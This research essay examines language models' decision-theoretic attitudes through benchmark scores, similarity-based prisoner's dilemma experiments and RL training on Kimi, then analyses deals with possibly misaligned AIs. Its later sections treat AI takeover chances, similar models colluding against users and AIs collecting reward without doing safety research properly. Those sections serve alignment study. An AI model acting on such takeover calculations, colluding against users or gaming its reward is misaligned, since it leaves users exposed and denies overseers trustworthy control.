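DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Caspar Oesterheld, about situations in which an agent's choice gives information about what similar agents do. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 questions test capability and have correct answers. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box.

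Models get nearly all of the capability questions right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 98 percent, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. If a model with a score that high defects against its own copy, it probably isn't because it failed to understand the argument for cooperating.

Stronger models also tend to favour the cooperative side of the argument. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models were more likely to take one box if they did well on the capability questions or on general tests of ability. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* describes an informal check from June 2025 in which every major model endorsed taking one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* repeated the check in early 2026 and found that models also choose to smoke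 in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking.

Anthropic included such a measurement in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its report on tests of the model. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, describes a nearly perfect trend: the better a model understands decision theory, the more it agrees with EDT. But when asked directly whether it endorses EDT, Opus 4.7 says no. FDT and EDT give the same answers to almost all the attitude questions, so the trend could equally be toward FDT.

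Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, set aside 16 questions that also measured something else and found 17 cases where Opus 4.7 departed from EDT. In 13 of them, FDT and EDT give the same answer, so the model departed from both. Updating on what one has observed makes a difference in only two of the 17. The benchmark has few questions of that kind, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, and its makers tentatively plan to add more. For now, a high score is weak evidence that a model is updateless, as the bargain with a captive AI requires.

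One of the questions Cooper set aside shows how hard it is to measure attitudes. In it, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will learn to behave as CDT recommends, and the model being tested has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model could give that answer just because the matter didn't seem worth a warning.

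### Playing against a similar player

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls language models surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, citing 100-round games with older models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5). GPT-4, however, defected permanently after the other player defected once. These games were repeated, so the results don't show whether a model would cooperate because its decision is correlated with the other player's.

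*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The table shows the results as the similarity score rose.

| Model | Response to a rising score |
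|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Switched sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Switched over several steps |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at 100% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Always defected |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

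The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. Kundu and colleagues sampled each decision only ten times, so the percentages are rough. A model with a 75 percent chance of cooperating would still cooperate all ten times in about one run in 18.

The scores at which these models switched are fairly sensible. Suppose cooperating means paying one point to give the other player two. If the other player matches the agent's move with a probability equal to the score and otherwise defects, cooperating is better when the score is above 50 percent. If the other player makes the opposite move whenever it doesn't match, the threshold is 75 percent. In the reasoning that Kundu and colleagues read, models usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player's move as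 something it couldn't control even when the score was 100 percent.

Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons that the players gave. Concern for their own payoff was important for every model, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. At high scores, up to 96 percent of the reasoning contained something like Hofstadter's argument for superrationality. So these models seem to cooperate for the reason that advocates of the decision-theoretic hope expect, without any goodwill toward the other player. (A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced its answer.)

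The models were much worse at judging whether a score was informative. Kundu and colleagues attributed the score to one of ten sources, including personality tests, moral dilemmas, and random coin tosses and die rolls. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that similar coin tosses don't predict how someone will play, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the random score reached 100 percent. Claude Haiku, which had oddly returned to defection at high scores, stopped doing so once the prompt named a source. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

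Whether models cooperate also depends on who measures their similarity. When Kundu and colleagues scored similarity by comparing models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the scores were so low that models shown them defected almost every time. When a model read another's answers and reasoning and rated the similarity itself, it usually gave a much higher rating, and the models cooperated far more. A superintelligence might likewise find itself similar to people or very different from them depending on what it compared, and these experiments give no reason to think it would choose the comparison that favoured people.

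None of the players was human. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with data on human players, but the models played other models. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which a model's cooperation depended on whether it expected the other player to reason as it did, rather than on whether the two were the same model. An AI could therefore cooperate with humans in principle, but it would have to think that people's choices followed the same reasoning as its own, which is much easier to believe of another AI. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents might collude against their users.

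### Training can change a model's decision theory

A model's present attitudes may not last. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers trained it on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, in which a model that cooperates loses one point and its copy gains two. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well.

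They sampled 16 of Kimi's answers to each prompt and scored each by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each defector meets eight cooperators and averages 16/15, or about 1.07 points. Each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and averages −1/15, or about −0.07. Training strengthens answers that score above the group's average, so it strengthens defection. Defectors outscore cooperators by the same amount in any mix, even though each answer would earn 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected. If all 16 make the same choice, none scores above average, so training never rewards cooperative answers for being matched by their copies.

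After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two switched the other way. The training contained only games, so the change spread to Kimi's views on abstract philosophy.

The new views depended heavily on the wording of the question. Before training, none of Kimi's answers called it irrational to cooperate with a twin, and afterwards 18 out of 20 did. But when the researchers asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi still answered "no" every time. In its reasoning, it came to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

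Models have also read the arguments these tests are meant to measure. In one answer from the start of training, Kimi named Hofstadter and superrationality, remarked that puzzles like this one are often designed to get a model to cooperate with its copy, and then cooperated. Such an answer may show what Kimi thinks the questioner wants to hear as much as what it would do with something at stake. The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which each said they preferred FDT 100 times out of 100 in the same experiment.

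The researchers stress that they chose a very simplified setting to make the effect easy to observe. Developers probably won't train their products on twin dilemmas, and the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker in more ordinary multi-agent training. Developers might also be able to reverse the effect easily. A reader who generally prefers FDT thought that even FDT should probably recommend defecting in this setting, and that Kimi may have moved toward CDT partly because people associate CDT with defecting.

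Other training methods have the opposite effect. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) mentions research in which one common kind of learning program came to behave more like a CDT agent, and several methods that produced behaviour like an EDT agent's. I think this is reasonable evidence against the view that any sufficiently capable AI will end up with LDT however people train it. Evidence from current models suggests that greater ability pushes them towards LDT, but a fairly short course of training moved Kimi part of the way back.

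### Would a model act on rewards from far away?

Matolcsi's scheme works only if an AI responds to rewards from people it will never meet, and none of these experiments offered a model such a reward. An AI that learned to seek reward through reinforcement learning might care only about the reward for its current task, not about planets in another branch.

Distant humans could instead promise to reward copies of the AI, like the captors Soares imagined. Its developers might have expected it to behave well because they controlled its reward, but if it took the promise seriously, anyone who might simulate it later could compete with them, including people or AIs with much worse aims than Matolcsi's.

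The models that cooperated based on coin tosses had no reason to trust the information they acted on, so some current models might act on a distant promise too. That would be a poor basis for hoping that a misaligned AI would cooperate, because future models may examine such claims more critically, as Kundu and colleagues point out. An AI able to take over the world would presumably be among the hardest to fool.

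### Deals that don't need correlation

People can also offer an AI an ordinary deal while they still control it. Suppose a developer suspects that a model has goals of its own, and promises to spend some money or computing power on those goals if the model reveals them. The model reveals its goals first, and the developer checks what it said before keeping the promise. Even a CDT agent has a reason to accept, because revealing its goals causes the developer to spend resources on them. Neither side has to resemble the other or work out a logical counterfactual.

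In the bargain with a captive AI, people had to trust the AI to keep its promise after they released it, but here the AI has to trust people. Let *t* be its chance of taking over if it stays quiet, and let a takeover be worth 1 to it. Suppose that revealing its goals ends that chance, and that the developer then gives it something worth *x* with probability *h*. Revealing its goals is better for the AI when *hx* is greater than *t*.

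| Chance of takeover if it stays quiet | Payment needed if it is sure of being paid | Payment needed if it gives this a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in a million** | a millionth | two millionths |
| **1 in 100** | 1% | 2% |
| **1 in 4** | 25% | 50% |

For a paperclip maximiser with linear utility, these are shares of the reachable universe, and two millionths of that still contains many galaxies. Ordinary deals therefore suit weak AIs, which have little chance of taking over, and AIs with modest wants. If a small payment would give an AI 90 percent of what it could ever want, and it thought it had a 50 percent chance of being paid, it would accept as long as its chance of taking over was below 45 percent.

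Without a court to enforce the promise, the developer's main reason to pay is that it will want to make deals with other AIs later. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain how repetition supports cooperation. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, and values the next round at a fraction *γ* of the present one. Under the usual payoffs, a player who always cooperates gets 3/(1 − *γ*) in total, and one who defects now gets 5 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). Cooperating is at least as good when *γ* is one half or more. If a single defection were worth 1,000 instead of 5, *γ* would have to be at least 0.998. An AI that could take over has a similar or stronger incentive to defect, since it would not need its reputation with humans after a takeover.

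Conitzer and Oesterheld call repetition a rather brittle solution. In one model they describe, players hear about one another's defections through a social network, and a gradual change in conditions can abruptly take the group from full cooperation to none. They also discuss disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before continuing. The steps must be arranged so that nobody gains by stopping partway. People could use this approach with an AI only to the extent that they could verify which options it had given up.

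The experiments by Kundu and colleagues give some idea of how well enforcement works with current models. They compared similarity scores with other ways of getting models to cooperate, using results from an earlier study by Tewolde and others. Binding contracts worked best. Similarity scores based on the models' answers to moral questions or personality tests came second, recovering about 72 percent of the best possible result. When models judged the similarity themselves, the best version recovered about 80 percent, roughly level with contracts, and the worst about 40 percent. But the players were bargaining over points in a prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model would believe a developer's promise of real payment.

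Tests of that kind could undermine the deals they are meant to study. If researchers promise to pay and don't, later models may read about it and trust the next offer less. Kundu and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with their random scores. They disclosed using them and warned that future evaluations could be less valid if models are familiar with such tricks.

A developer also can't base rewards on results it can't judge. Redwood Research is especially interested in AIs that do safety research which humans can't follow closely. Such an AI might get its reward without doing the work properly. Redwood proposes to satisfy the AI's wishes anyway when doing so takes few resources, so that it can concentrate on the research instead of on getting more reward. This is closer to a salary than to payment for each task, and it helps only if the AI has some inclination to do the research once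 its other wants are met.
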